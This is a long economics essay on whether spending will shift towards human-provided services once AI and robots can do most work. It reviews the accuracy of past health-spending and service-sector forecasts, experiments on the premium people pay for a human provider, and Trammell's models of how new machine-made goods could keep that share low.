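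The 2007 study projected what would happen if federal law stayed the same, though its authors expected the law to change. They also wrote that their figures would "undoubtedly prove to be inaccurate in one direction or another". Congress did change the law, notably through the Affordable Care Act of 2010. But growth in spending per beneficiary had begun to slow several years earlier, so new legislation can explain only part of the error.

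### Baumol's 62 per cent

In an op-ed about his book *The Cost Disease* (2012), Baumol calculated that health care would rise from 15 per cent of the average American's income in 2005 to 62 per cent in 2105 if its costs kept growing at their recent rate. He attributed the rise to the cost disease, but he calculated it by extending past growth rates. An excerpt on NYU Stern's website gives the amounts per person, with health spending rising from $6,400 to $213,000 and all other spending from $35,400 to $130,000.

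These amounts imply that health spending grows by about 3.6 per cent a year and all other spending by 1.3 per cent. At those rates, health would have made up about 22 per cent of spending in 2025, which is 3.5 points above the official estimate of 18.4 per cent. A forecast of no change since 2005 would have been about 3 points too low, so Baumol's extrapolation did slightly worse than assuming no change, and CBO's did much worse.

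Between 2005 and 2025, health spending grew about 1.1 per cent a year faster than other spending, half the gap that Baumol assumed. If the smaller gap lasted until 2105, health would make up about 35 per cent of spending instead of 62.

Baumol's main argument was that people could afford expensive health care because they would be much richer, and this did not depend on the exact share. In his projection, their other spending still rises almost fourfold. *The Cost Disease*, an Incidental Economist blog post summarizing the relevant chapter, points out that this requires innovation to continue at its recent pace.

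### Hall and Jones on the value of life

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), derived their forecast from what people want. In their model, people divide their income between health and everything else, and health spending buys extra years of life. As people get richer, a third car or another television adds less and less to their satisfaction. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in this way, and richer people enjoy each year more. The best share for health is given by

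health share / (1 − health share) = a / b

where a is the percentage rise in life expectancy from 1 per cent more health spending, and b is the percentage rise in satisfaction per year from 1 per cent more of everything else. Both fall as people get richer. If b falls faster, health takes a growing share.

Hall and Jones assumed that income per person would grow by 2.31 per cent a year. In most versions of their model, the best share to spend on health exceeded 30 per cent by 2050, with a range from 23 to 45 per cent. The result depends heavily on how fast the value of other consumption falls and on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. If Americans valued a life at $5 million instead of $3 million, the model implies that they should already have been spending 28 per cent on health in 2000, almost twice what they actually spent.

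It is too early to judge a forecast for 2050, but health spending has been close to the forecast path so far. Hall and Jones measured health spending as a share of consumption and government purchases. That share was 15.4 per cent in 2000, about a tenth higher than health spending's share of GDP. If the two measures still differ by that proportion, Hall and Jones's measure would now be about 20 per cent. Growth at a constant rate from 15.4 per cent in 2000 to 30 per cent in 2050 would have brought it to 21.5 per cent by 2025.

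The timing fits less well. The health share rose rapidly between 2000 and 2010, when real GDP grew by only 1.5 per cent a year, and almost stopped rising after 2010, when income growth recovered. A model driven by income would predict the opposite, although health spending responds to income with a delay, and a recession temporarily raises the share by reducing GDP. Hall and Jones calculated what Americans should spend, so even a correct figure for 2050 would not prove that people had spent the money for the reasons in the model.

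### The official ten-year forecasts

Government actuaries have published health projections since 1986. Getzen (2016), in *Accuracy of Long-Range Actuarial Projections of Health Care Costs*, scored 17 of them. This table shows four of those and one later forecast, using the shares of GDP as published:

| Forecast | Predicted share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 16.4% in 2000 | just under 14% |
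| 1992 | 18.1% in 2000 | just under 14% |
| 2001 | 15.9% in 2010 | 17.9% |
| 2008 | 19.5% in 2017 | 18.0% |
| For 2017–26 | 19.7% in 2026 | 18.7% (estimate) |

The 1991 forecast comes from Sonnefeld, Waldo and colleagues, in *Projections of national health expenditures through the year 2000*, and is a share of gross national product, a measure very close to GDP. A year later, *National health expenditures projections through 2030*, by Burner, Waldo and McKusick, raised the forecast by almost two points, to 18 per cent by 2000, which CBO also expected. Burner and colleagues split spending into population, prices, use of services and other factors, continued recent trends until 1995, and then moved gradually to slower long-run rates. Health spending reached 18 per cent of GDP about 17 years later than forecast. They also expected 32 per cent by 2030, while the latest official projection is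 20.6 per cent for 2034.

These forecasters had just seen several years of very fast growth, but the health share then barely changed between 1993 and 2000. Many analysts attribute this stability to managed care, in which insurers restrict the choice of doctors and treatments and bargain over fees. The 2001 forecast, which actuaries published just after this stable period, was too low.

The 2001 forecast also shows that offsetting errors can make a bad forecast look accurate. It put health spending in 2010 at $2,637 billion, and the actual figure was $2,594 billion. But the actuaries had expected too much inflation and economic growth, and too little growth in the health share. Statisticians also later revised the starting figure upwards. The effects on the dollar total almost cancelled out. The 1987 forecast underestimated growth in the health share by 2 per cent a year for five years, then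 overestimated it by 2 per cent a year for the next five, so its error over the full ten years was zero.

Even so, the forecasts after 1998 were a success. The actuaries had revised their method to take more account of economic growth and budget limits, including the delay before these affect health spending. Getzen found that the first three ten-year forecasts made this way were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year in the growth of the health share. An error of that size would put a share of 17 per cent off by about 0.7 points after ten years. A forecast of no change would have been far less accurate, because the share grew by 2.6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010.

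Later forecasts have been less accurate. CEPR (2019), a Washington think tank, found that the forecast made in 2008 for 2017 was 1.5 percentage points too high. PNHP, a doctors' group, quotes a CMS forecast that the share would rise from 17.9 per cent in 2016 to 19.7 per cent in 2026. If the current estimate of 18.7 per cent for 2026 is right, that forecast will be 1 point too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 0.8 points too low.

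Getzen concluded that the official method works reasonably well for ten years but misses turning points, and may be of limited use beyond twenty. From the record since 1960, he calculated that the health share might plausibly grow by 0.7 to 3.5 per cent a year over a decade. But he noted that it had hardly grown between 1929 and 1956, and warned that growth could suddenly return to zero. Between 2012 and 2024 the share grew by roughly 0.3 per cent a year, though revisions to the statistics make the exact rate uncertain.

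### Fourastié and Gershuny on services as a whole

The French economist Jean Fourastié predicted in *Le Grand Espoir du XXe siècle* (1949) that most people in rich countries would eventually work in services. He expected demand for food and then for manufactured goods to be satisfied, while demand for services kept growing. Because technology improved slowly in services, meeting that demand would require many more workers.

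He was right about the direction, even though manufactured goods had been gaining share faster than services in the United States for fifty years. His reasoning about what people would want more of predicted the direction better than extending that trend would have.

Fourastié's categories were less successful. He grouped activities by how fast their technology improved, so slow progress was part of his definition of a service. Telephone calls and air travel are services in the ordinary sense, yet productivity in both has grown fast. Someone who accepted his forecast in 1949 could have been right about the total but badly wrong about which services would need more workers.

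In *After Industrial Society?* (1978), the British social scientist Jonathan Gershuny argued that households would increasingly serve themselves, buying a washing machine instead of paying a laundry, a television instead of cinema tickets, and a car instead of train fares. He thought many new service jobs were for people, such as designers and managers, who helped produce these goods. An economy could therefore have a growing number of service workers while households bought fewer services.

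Gershuny was right about laundries, cinemas and the decline of domestic servants. Bednar and Pretnar's findings on time use also support his emphasis on what people do for themselves with the goods they buy. But services' share of American consumer spending kept rising. Households could buy washing machines, but not machines that could perform surgery or teach a degree course.

Gershuny's forecast failed for services that no household machine could provide, so it might do better if machines could provide them. In the clinic example, the patients who end up buying diagnostic machines for their homes are doing what he described.

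### Ricardo and Keynes on new wants

In the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, the economist David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. He argued that employers who put their money into machines might have less left to pay workers, and that some workers would lose their jobs. He also thought workers were better off when the rich spent on servants rather than fine furniture, which is close to the modern argument about human services. Ricardo gave no date or number. He was right that particular groups of workers could suffer, but his analysis largely left out new products. Over the next century, workers who left farms and hand trades found jobs making and selling things that did not exist in 1821.

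In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that people might then work about fifteen hours a week. Living standards in the United States and Britain have reached that range, but full-time employees still commonly work more than twice as many hours as he expected.

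New wants partly explain Keynes's error. People who work full time now spend much of their pay on flights, phones and medical treatments that he could not have listed. He recognised that the desire to be better off than others might have no limit, but he expected people's other needs to be satisfied. Some people also work long hours because they enjoy their jobs or their employers insist, so his error doesn't measure the effect of new goods alone.

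### Which errors could a better demand model have avoided?

"Policy change" in this table includes changes in private insurers' rules. Most of the forecasts went wrong for several reasons, and the table gives the one that seems most important.

| Forecast | Main source of error | Would a better demand model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Health, 1991–92 | Policy change | Very little |
| Health, 2001 | Wrong parameters | Perhaps |
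| CBO (2007) and Baumol (2012) | Wrong parameters, with some policy change | Perhaps |
| Fourastié | Wrong categories | Yes, if it separated services by how they could be produced |
| Gershuny | Wrong parameters (how readily machines replace each service) | Yes, for existing machines |
| Ricardo and Keynes | Unforeseen goods | Not if its list of goods was fixed |

CBO and Baumol did not use demand models for their projections. A model of how demand for health responds to income might do better, but estimates of that response conflict. Hall and Jones report that health spending rises more than in proportion to income across countries, while among individual Americans the income elasticity seems to be well below one. Hubmer's estimate for out-of-pocket health and social care was 1.35. If income grew 2 per cent a year for a century, an elasticity of 1.35 would double a 15 per cent share to 30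 per cent, while an elasticity of 0.75 would reduce it to 9 per cent. Insurance is one likely reason for the low estimates, since an insured patient's choice of treatment depends less on what she can afford. A demand model that ignored insurance could have produced a worse forecast than a simple trend.

A better model of what consumers want would not have predicted managed care. CBO's forecasts for 2010 to 2020 also overestimated Medicaid spending on long-term care. This care helps elderly and disabled people with daily life, and is probably closer to a human service than most of medicine is. State governments help decide who receives it through Medicaid and how much of it Medicaid pays for. Where governments or insurers pay, forecasting spending requires forecasting their decisions as well as what patients want.

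New goods may have been the most important influence on health spending over the long run. Health spending rose from 4.7 per cent of American GDP in 1960 to 14.9 per cent in 2005, on CBO's measure. Meyerson and colleagues report that most analysts consider new medical technology the main cause, and that rising incomes and wider insurance explain little of the growth in recent decades. An economist in 1960 could not have estimated demand for treatments that nobody had invented. More recently, MedTech Dive reported that spending in 2025 grew faster than the official actuaries had expected, partly because of demand for new weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

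Hall and Jones accept that technology matters but argue that companies and governments develop expensive treatments because richer people value longer lives highly. If they are right, a model of broad wants, such as the wish to live longer, could have predicted the rise in health spending without listing the new treatments. But it could not have predicted in 1960 how much of the money would go to nurses and how much to scanners and drugs.

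## How much money and time will people give for a human provider?

Once machines can do a nurse's or teacher's work, spending on human nurses and teachers will depend on the human premium, the most extra money a buyer would pay to get the same service from a person instead of a machine. To forecast that spending, economists need to know both the average premium and how premiums vary between buyers, because the variation determines how many buyers switch to the machine when the price gap widens.

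Suppose two clinics each have ten patients, who can hear their diagnosis from a machine for $20. At both clinics, the average patient would pay $50 extra to hear it from a doctor.

| Premiums | Spending on doctors at $60 a visit | Spending on doctors at $80 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| All ten patients would pay $50 extra | $600 | $0 |
| Five would pay $10 extra and five $90 | $300 | $400 |

When doctors raise their price from $60 to $80, one clinic's spending on them disappears and the other's grows by a third.

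### What exclusivity adds

Imas's case rests partly on two sets of experiments about exclusivity. *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In a university laboratory, 118 people each received $15 and the chance to buy a custom T-shirt. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random and sold the shirt at that price to anyone who had bid more. Bidding honestly was the best strategy, because a bid affected whether participants bought the shirt but not what they paid.

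In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from bidding. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others, which is the doubling Imas cites. The average bid was $1.69 higher. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly $0.15 to $3.20 for that difference, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In later online experiments, people bid for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Among 100 participants, the median bid rose from $4 to $6 when 40 per cent of them, chosen at random, would be unable to buy. In another experiment, with 446 participants, some knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 when the number of people who might miss out rose from one to three, although a fifth of them bid less. The effect was slightly weaker among people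 who knew nothing about the others' wishes, and it disappeared among those who knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did.

People in these experiments wanted a T-shirt more because others couldn't have it, regardless of who had sewn it. None of them chose between a person and a machine.

In newer work, Imas and Graelin Mandel had participants bid real money for art prints described as made by a person or with AI. In his essay, Imas reports that being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints and 21 per cent to AI-made ones. If the two kinds were worth the same in large editions, a one-off human print would be worth 19 per cent more than a one-off AI print. But Imas told Patel that a run of 500 copies lowered the value of human prints and made "no difference" to AI ones. Neither account gives the number of bidders or a margin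 of error, so the gap between 44 and 21 per cent could be much less certain than it looks.

### What people say about creative work and what they pay

People generally rate the same painting, song or text lower if they think a machine made it. The studies listed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) find this even among participants who can't tell human-made work from machine-made work. The usual explanations are that people value the artist's effort, a connection to the artist, and the experience behind the work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

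None of those respondents had to pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used real incentives to measure how much money and work 654 people would give to finish a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Readers thought less of the story with the AI label, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in how long they read, what they would pay or how much they would work. The experiment shows that a lower opinion need not mean lower spending. However, someone who has started a story may want to know how it ends, so the same readers might still choose a human author in a bookshop.

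Buyers can also prefer work made by AI. In *The Creativity of AI*, an experiment from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, AI-generated drawings of landscapes attracted higher bids, apparently because they looked better. Goldberg and Lam studied creative goods and found, according to Stanford GSB, that AI-generated work benefits consumers and can substitute for work by people. Goldberg considers it a real concern that AI might push people out of such markets.

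Older technologies have replaced human providers in some settings but not others. In his essay for EIG, a Washington think tank, Ozimek points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, although the player piano dates from 1895. Cinemas stopped hiring musicians once films had sound, possibly because audiences had come for the film, whereas a pianist is part of an evening at a bar. Imas's example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and later reversed course and hired more baristas per store. But it also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the baristas.

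### Emotional support, therapy and medicine

Care and therapy are closer to what Imas means by relational services. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,951 people to recall a recent emotional experience and let them choose whether to share it with an AI or another participant. Between 63 and 76 per cent chose the AI, depending on the study. Those who chose the AI expected a person to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental. For them, the human premium might well be negative. But the other participant was a stranger, and when the researchers asked a different group about talking to "a human", without specifying a stranger, more people preferred the human.

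In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI got better ratings than human partners only from people who had chosen it. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But judging by the group sizes, about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had chosen AI at the outset. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger, found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared, and changed their minds in favour of humans. The longer study better supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion. Over 28 days, daily conversations with an AI shifted the preferences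 of 981 people towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations became personal.

In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026), users of Ash, an AI therapy tool, gave several reasons for preferring a human therapist. Some complained that Ash was too positive and never challenged them, which better software could fix. Others said they were more likely to keep a commitment made to a person, or that nothing was at stake in a simulated relationship. They might still prefer a human however much the software improved.

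Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than physical or mental health. Many wanted to stay involved or make the final decision themselves, and those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. This reluctance doesn't imply demand for human providers, since someone who would rather write her own journal than let an AI do it won't hire a person to write it either.

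### From a premium to a forecast

None of these experiments measures an income elasticity. Suppose a household that spends $50,000 a year would pay $40 extra for a music lesson with a human teacher. Its spending then rises to $500,000, and it takes the same number of lessons. If the premium stays at $40, its share of the household's budget falls by nine-tenths. The share stays constant if the premium rises to $400, and grows only if the premium rises further. Imas argues that the desire for exclusivity matters more as people get richer, but his experiments with Madarász varied how many people missed out, and gave bidders only $10 or $15 to spend.

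Tastes may also change. The people in these studies grew up with human teachers and doctors, and compared them with the machines of 2025 or 2026. Their children may be used to excellent machine tutors, or may value human tutors more because they are rarer. If a month of conversations can shift preferences, answers given today are weak evidence about preferences in thirty years.

The surveys that Imas proposed to Patel would use conjoint analysis to measure willingness to pay, task by task. Respondents choose between versions of a service that differ in price and other features, and researchers infer from the choices what each feature is worth. One version of a doctor's visit could be fully automated, and another could add a doctor who only delivers the diagnosis. Imas also wants to know how readily people would give up the doctor as the price rises, which is what distinguishes the two clinics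 in the earlier example. He accepts that his argument fails if replacing the person doesn't reduce the value of the service enough, or reduces it in too few jobs. These surveys would still only record what people say they would pay. A better test would offer rich and poor buyers the choice for real money and be repeated every few years.

### The cost in hours

A human service usually takes time as well as money. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that people have a roughly fixed amount of time, so the main thing they give up to enjoy one activity is often another activity. Suppose a concert ticket costs $40 and the best alternative evening is worth $90 to you. You will go only if the concert is worth at least $130 to you. If machine-made entertainment improves until the alternative evening is worth $300, you might turn down a free ticket to a concert you would have enjoyed.

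In his Forethought essay, Trammell adds this cost to his earlier formula for satisfaction:

u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is the share of a person's time spent with human services, from 0 to 1. K is the quantity of machine goods, and N is their quality. A person who spent all her time on machine goods would get satisfaction of N(1 − e^(−K)), which we can call M. If she spent all of it with human services, she would get 1. The formula then simplifies to

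u = M + L × (1 − M)

If M is below 1, more time with human services always makes her better off, so she chooses L = 1. If M is above 1, every minute with them makes her worse off, and she chooses L = 0. M can exceed 1 only if N does, and the switch happens when K passes ln(N / (N − 1)):

| Quality of machine goods (N) | Quantity (K) at which L falls to zero |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.1 | 2.4 |
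| 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Price does not appear in this condition, so once M is above 1 people refuse human services even if they are free. At K = 10, human services took 99 per cent of spending in Trammell's first formula, but they take none in the new one when N is also 10. The results differ because in the first formula people could enjoy any amount of machine goods without spending less time on human services.

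The sudden switch from all to nothing comes from assuming that the fiftieth hour of company in a week is worth as much as the first. If the last term is instead √L, the first hours are worth the most, and the best choice is L = 1/(4M²) as long as M is at least one half. With 112 waking hours a week, a person would spend 28 hours with human services at M = 1, 7 hours at M = 2 and about 17 minutes at M = 10. In this version, time with human services never falls to zero, but it becomes very small as machine goods improve.

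Even a few minutes a week with the right person could be expensive, because people who have nearly all the machine goods they want might give up a great many of them for that time. But if everyone wanted only 17 minutes of other people's time and had many hours of their own to sell, competition would keep the price of most people's time low.

Some human services take none of the buyer's time. A nanny frees hours for the parents. A robot nanny would too, so the parents' choice between them depends on how much they value having a person. A meal takes as long to eat whoever cooks it. Trammell replies that appetite and space at home are limited, like time, so a handmade chair takes the place of a more comfortable one.

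Machines can also make time with people more enjoyable, as modern sound systems have done for concerts. In the formula, this would raise the value of human services above 1, so M would have to rise further to displace them. Trammell expects machine performances to improve at least as much once robots can do everything performers can. But he admits that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play better. N therefore has to measure how much people enjoy machine goods, which may not be high even when the goods are technically superior.

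Imas accepts that time limits demand for human services, but thinks demand can grow over a very wide range before the limit matters. His essay does not estimate that range, which depends mostly on how fast N grows.

### Status and its rivals

Demand for status, which Imas expects to be hard to satisfy, may be less limited by time. Ozimek once ate at a restaurant that employed two men only to open the door and greet customers by name, which took a few seconds of each diner's time. A rich person could employ hundreds of people for services that brief.

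But people can also get status from things that need no human provider. Imas and Madarász's examples of exclusivity include early Gmail invitations and a smartphone that its maker sold only to randomly chosen applicants. A company with robot factories could ration its products in the same way. Beachfront land and historical artefacts are scarce even if no one rations them. In the print experiment, exclusivity also raised the value of AI-made work, at least in the version of the result in Imas's essay.

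Trammell thinks the rich will at first bid up the price of everything scarce, including human services, but will increasingly compete for status through what they own. People already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous restaurants, and he suspects that Elon Musk bought Twitter partly for this reason. Owning some of these assets still involves paying people, such as a football club's players. A fleet of spacecraft built by robots would not, and it might bring its owner more status.

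Even where status attaches to people, it may attach to very few of them. If buyers want a particular chef or singer because everyone else does, other chefs and singers are poor substitutes. The share of spending on human services could then stay high while most of the money went to a few stars.

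## Could new goods reverse the shift towards human services?

Trammell's main objection to Imas is that surveys and experiments can't include most of what people will buy after transformative AI, because nobody has invented it yet.

In his Forethought essay, Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. Their neighbours own horses, eat cheese and live in yurts, and very few people sing for a living. The economists expect Mongolians to get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until every family has all it wants, while a song will always take a singer the same time. They conclude that singers will one day receive all spending. A thousand years later, singers receive almost none. Trammell thinks this is mostly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

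Trammell has told several versions of the story. The one in his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* is set in a kingdom, the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is the horse, and the one he told Patel in June 2026 is about Mongolians in 1400. In every version, the economists reason correctly from the existing goods but wrongly assume that no new ones will appear.

Trammell's Mongolian example is weak historical evidence. He gives no figures for Mongolian spending and told Patel he was no expert on the society. Until the last two centuries or so, most people had too little food and clothing, so they might have spent little on singers even if nobody had invented anything. People today hear far more singing than any medieval Mongolian did, but recording lets one singer supply millions of listeners.

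### How fast does invention have to be?

Trammell's formula for satisfaction now becomes

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is still machine output per person, and L is human services, which stay at 1. N is the range of machine-made goods people have invented, and also the most satisfaction those goods can provide. The price of machine output is now proportional to e^(−K/N), and the price of human services is still proportional to e^(−1), or about 0.37.

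| Range of machine-made goods (N) | Machine output per person (K) | Machine spending per $1 of human services | Human services share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | $7.36 | 12% |
| 10 | 200 | almost nothing | nearly 100% |
| 32 | 200 | $1.05 | 49% |
| 100 | 200 | $73.58 | 1.3% |

The Mongolian economists expected a move from the top row to the second. Trammell thinks history has been more like a move from the top row to the bottom, with machine output and the range of goods both growing tenfold.

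A steady supply of new goods isn't enough to stop the human services share from rising. In the row with N at 32, the range of goods has more than tripled, yet the share has risen from 12 to 49 per cent because machine output grew faster. To keep the share at 12 per cent while K rises from 20 to 200, N has to rise from 10 to a little over 46. For the next tenfold rise in K, N has to grow about 6.5-fold, and for the one after that about 7.4-fold. The range of goods therefore has to grow at a rate ever closer to that of machine output, or human services eventually dominate spending.

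The result also depends on what new goods do for people. Trammell says satisfaction from spending might instead be N(1 − e^(−K)), without the N in the exponent. In that version, new goods make any quantity of machine output more satisfying, but people tire of extra quantity as quickly as before. The human services share is 12 per cent when N is 10 and K is 2. If both grow tenfold, it rises to nearly 100 per cent, whereas in the table a tenfold rise in both cut it to 1.3 per cent. A better film for the same evening is this kind of new good. A holiday in orbit is closer to the new goods in the table, since it gives people a use for far more machine output.

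Trammell responds to the problem of slow invention by pointing out that machines can do the research. In a further version of the formula, a fraction of all machines invents goods and the rest make them. Suppose half of all machines do research, and ideas are so hard to find that the range of goods doubles only when the number of research machines quadruples. Once people have plenty of the existing goods, quadrupling the total number of machines still doubles the satisfaction that machine-made goods provide. This is faster than logarithmic growth, the dividing line in his original example, so machines' share of income keeps rising.

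But much of that income would pay for research. Trammell expects that if ideas keep getting harder to find, research could take a share of income approaching 100 per cent, leaving almost nothing for making the goods. The effect on the human services share depends on whether consumers or investors pay for the research. If companies recover its cost through the prices of new products, it is part of consumer spending and lowers the human services share. If investors are still paying for research into products that nobody can buy yet, it counts as investment, and human services could keep a large share of consumer spending while shrinking to almost nothing as a share of GDP.

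### Soda, oil and computers

Trammell's best-documented analogy is Coca-Cola. Americans drink several times as much soda per person as they did a century ago. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today, because other companies brought out new drinks. If 7Up had been the only other brand, and its maker had produced more and more of it while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, people would have grown tired of 7Up. Its price would have collapsed, and Coke would have taken most of the money spent on soda.

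The high price of a scarce good is a reason to invent a substitute. If no new sodas had appeared, Coke would have become ever more expensive, and a company that developed a rival would have had ever more to gain. Trammell argues that if a fixed supply of Coke kept a constant share of a growing GDP, someone could eventually devote a planet's worth of resources to a single ounce of a new drink, and still nobody would trade an ounce of Coke for it. He finds this hard to believe of a drink, and only somewhat easier to believe of a human performance. In a model with fixed goods, rising prices increase the share of spending on human services, but in reality they would also increase the reward for replacing people.

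But a single recipe is much narrower than all human services. The Coca-Cola Company also launched Sprite and Diet Coke after 1940, and Trammell's figures treat their sales as spending on goods other than Coca-Cola Original. If the relational sector is more like the company than the recipe, its share of spending depends on how much of the new spending goes to its own new products.

New uses can raise the share of spending on something even as it becomes more plentiful. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel, but its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold, as people found ways to run cars and jet engines on it and turn it into plastics. Trammell expects AI and robots to be more versatile than oil. He also says that no law guarantees new uses for whatever is plentiful, and that water takes a smaller share of spending where there is more of it. Cotton cloth is another counterexample,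 since Bessen found that by 1995 Americans bought hardly any more of it when its price fell.

Computing is the closest of these cases to AI, and its share of spending moved in the opposite direction from oil's. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, shows that the share of American output that goes to information technology has fallen since about 2000. It fell because prices dropped faster than computers spread. survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), an unofficial write-up of a talk by Jones, puts the share at just under 4.5 per cent at its peak in 2000 and about 3 per cent recently. Jones also notes that the number of transistors on a desktop computer has grown 100-million-fold since the 1970s.

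People found many new uses for computers after 2000, including smartphones and streaming, but those uses grew more slowly than the supply of computing power, as in the row of the table where N is 32. Trammell told Patel that one could describe Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

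Patel thinks AI may have ended this decline. He said that an H100, a chip used to run AI models, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Imas agreed that this is what Trammell's argument predicts when people find a valuable new use for machines. But a temporary shortage of chips could also raise the rental price, and one price is weak evidence that a 25-year decline has ended. The falling share of computing also doesn't show that human services gained, because it covers only one kind of machine and the labour share fell over the same period.

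### New work for people

In a reply to Trammell under his own essay, Imas called the example of performers a "red herring" because his relational sector is much broader. The Mongolian economists' forecast would have looked much better if they had predicted more spending on healers, teachers and innkeepers as well as singers, since health care alone now accounts for 18 per cent of American GDP. But that spending includes drugs, scanners and a lot of work that patients would be happy for a machine to do. The Mongolian story can support either side, depending on how much of modern medicine and teaching counts as a human service.

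Imas also expects some of the new goods to be relational, since rich people today still favour human services despite all the machine-made products they could buy. In the interview with Patel, he contrasted human workers with horses. Riders cared about getting somewhere, so a car could replace the horse completely, but a patient may lose something when a machine replaces the nurse.

Trammell's formula can also include new human services. If people invent many more of them, people would tire of human company more slowly. However many they invent, this can raise spending on human services by a factor of at most 2.7, because the hours of human time do not increase. In the bottom row of the table, the human services share would rise from 1.3 per cent to no more than 3.6 per cent. To bring it back to 12 per cent, each hour of human service would have to become ten times as valuable to the person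 receiving it.

Imas expects doctors and teachers to provide a better service once machines take over their paperwork and they can concentrate on people. Other inventions let one person's work reach a huge audience. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that he makes a living from podcasts, which did not exist thirty years ago. He thinks listeners want a particular person with particular flaws. He also argues that AI may increase this demand, because AI systems tailor what they produce to each user and people still want something in common to talk about. But an AI-made programme could also go out to everyone, so human podcasters may not keep that advantage. A podcaster also needs no more hours of work to reach a million listeners than to reach a thousand.

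The broadest evidence on new human work comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). They compared successive editions of the index of about 30,000 occupational titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify jobs, and estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work.

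The estimate is rough. The Bureau doesn't publish the number of people with each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers had new jobs. In full census records for 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the share of workers rose less than one for one with the share of titles. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. The Bureau added "Sommelier" in 2010, long after people had begun advising diners on wine, because the job had become common enough to list.

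Even if the 60 per cent is about right, much of it is weak evidence about life after transformative AI. Wind turbine technicians and cybersecurity analysts have jobs because no machine could do all of the work. When machines can learn a new task as soon as it appears, new products may create no such jobs. Other titles on the list, such as mental-health counsellor (1970), hypnotherapist (1980) and drama therapist (2018), are better evidence for Imas's view, because clients may care that a person does the work. Autor and colleagues think that many new titles arose from changes in tastes, incomes and the make-up of the population, without any new technology. So demand for new kinds of human service has grown before, though their data do not show what share of spending went to these services.

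They also found that inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produces led to new job titles, while inventions that took over workers' tasks did not. Since 1980, inventions that take over tasks seem to have reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, and the positive effect of inventions that improve or extend output has not grown to match. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too imprecise for firm conclusions. They also could not count new tasks that went straight to machines, so their list of new human jobs does not show what share of new tasks went to people.

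### Which side does invention favour?

Imas and Trammell agree that new goods will appear. They disagree about whether enough of those goods will need a person to provide them, and about whether AI will change the balance between machine-made and human-provided goods.

Inventors tend to work on products that people are spending more on. Xavier Jaravel's study of American retail products from 2004 to 2013, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Recent product innovations favor the wealthy* (2016), found that growing demand for a type of product led companies to invent more of it and lowered its relative price. The rich benefited most because their spending power was growing, and quality-adjusted inflation was 0.65 percentage points a year lower for high-income households than for low-income ones. If spending did move towards human services, inventors would presumably turn to those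 services too, but they could either help nurses and teachers or replace them. An inventor who replaces a nurse can keep much of her former wage, which makes replacement tempting wherever patients will accept it.

Carvalho and colleagues found that households in the top tenth by income move about 10 per cent of their spending from firms with patents to firms without them. In their model, growing inequality therefore slows invention, because companies earn less from inventing mass-market products. This effect accounts, in the model, for about 40 per cent of the fall in American growth per person, from 2.13 per cent a year in the 1980s to 1.65 per cent in the 2010s. If AI's gains went to a small group with similar tastes to these households, there might be fewer new machine-made goods than Trammell expects.

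That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that nobody invents new exclusive goods. Patents are also a poor record of invention in human services, because a new style of teaching or a new kind of restaurant is rarely patented. Firms that serve the rich could therefore have few patents either because they invent little or because they invent things nobody patents.

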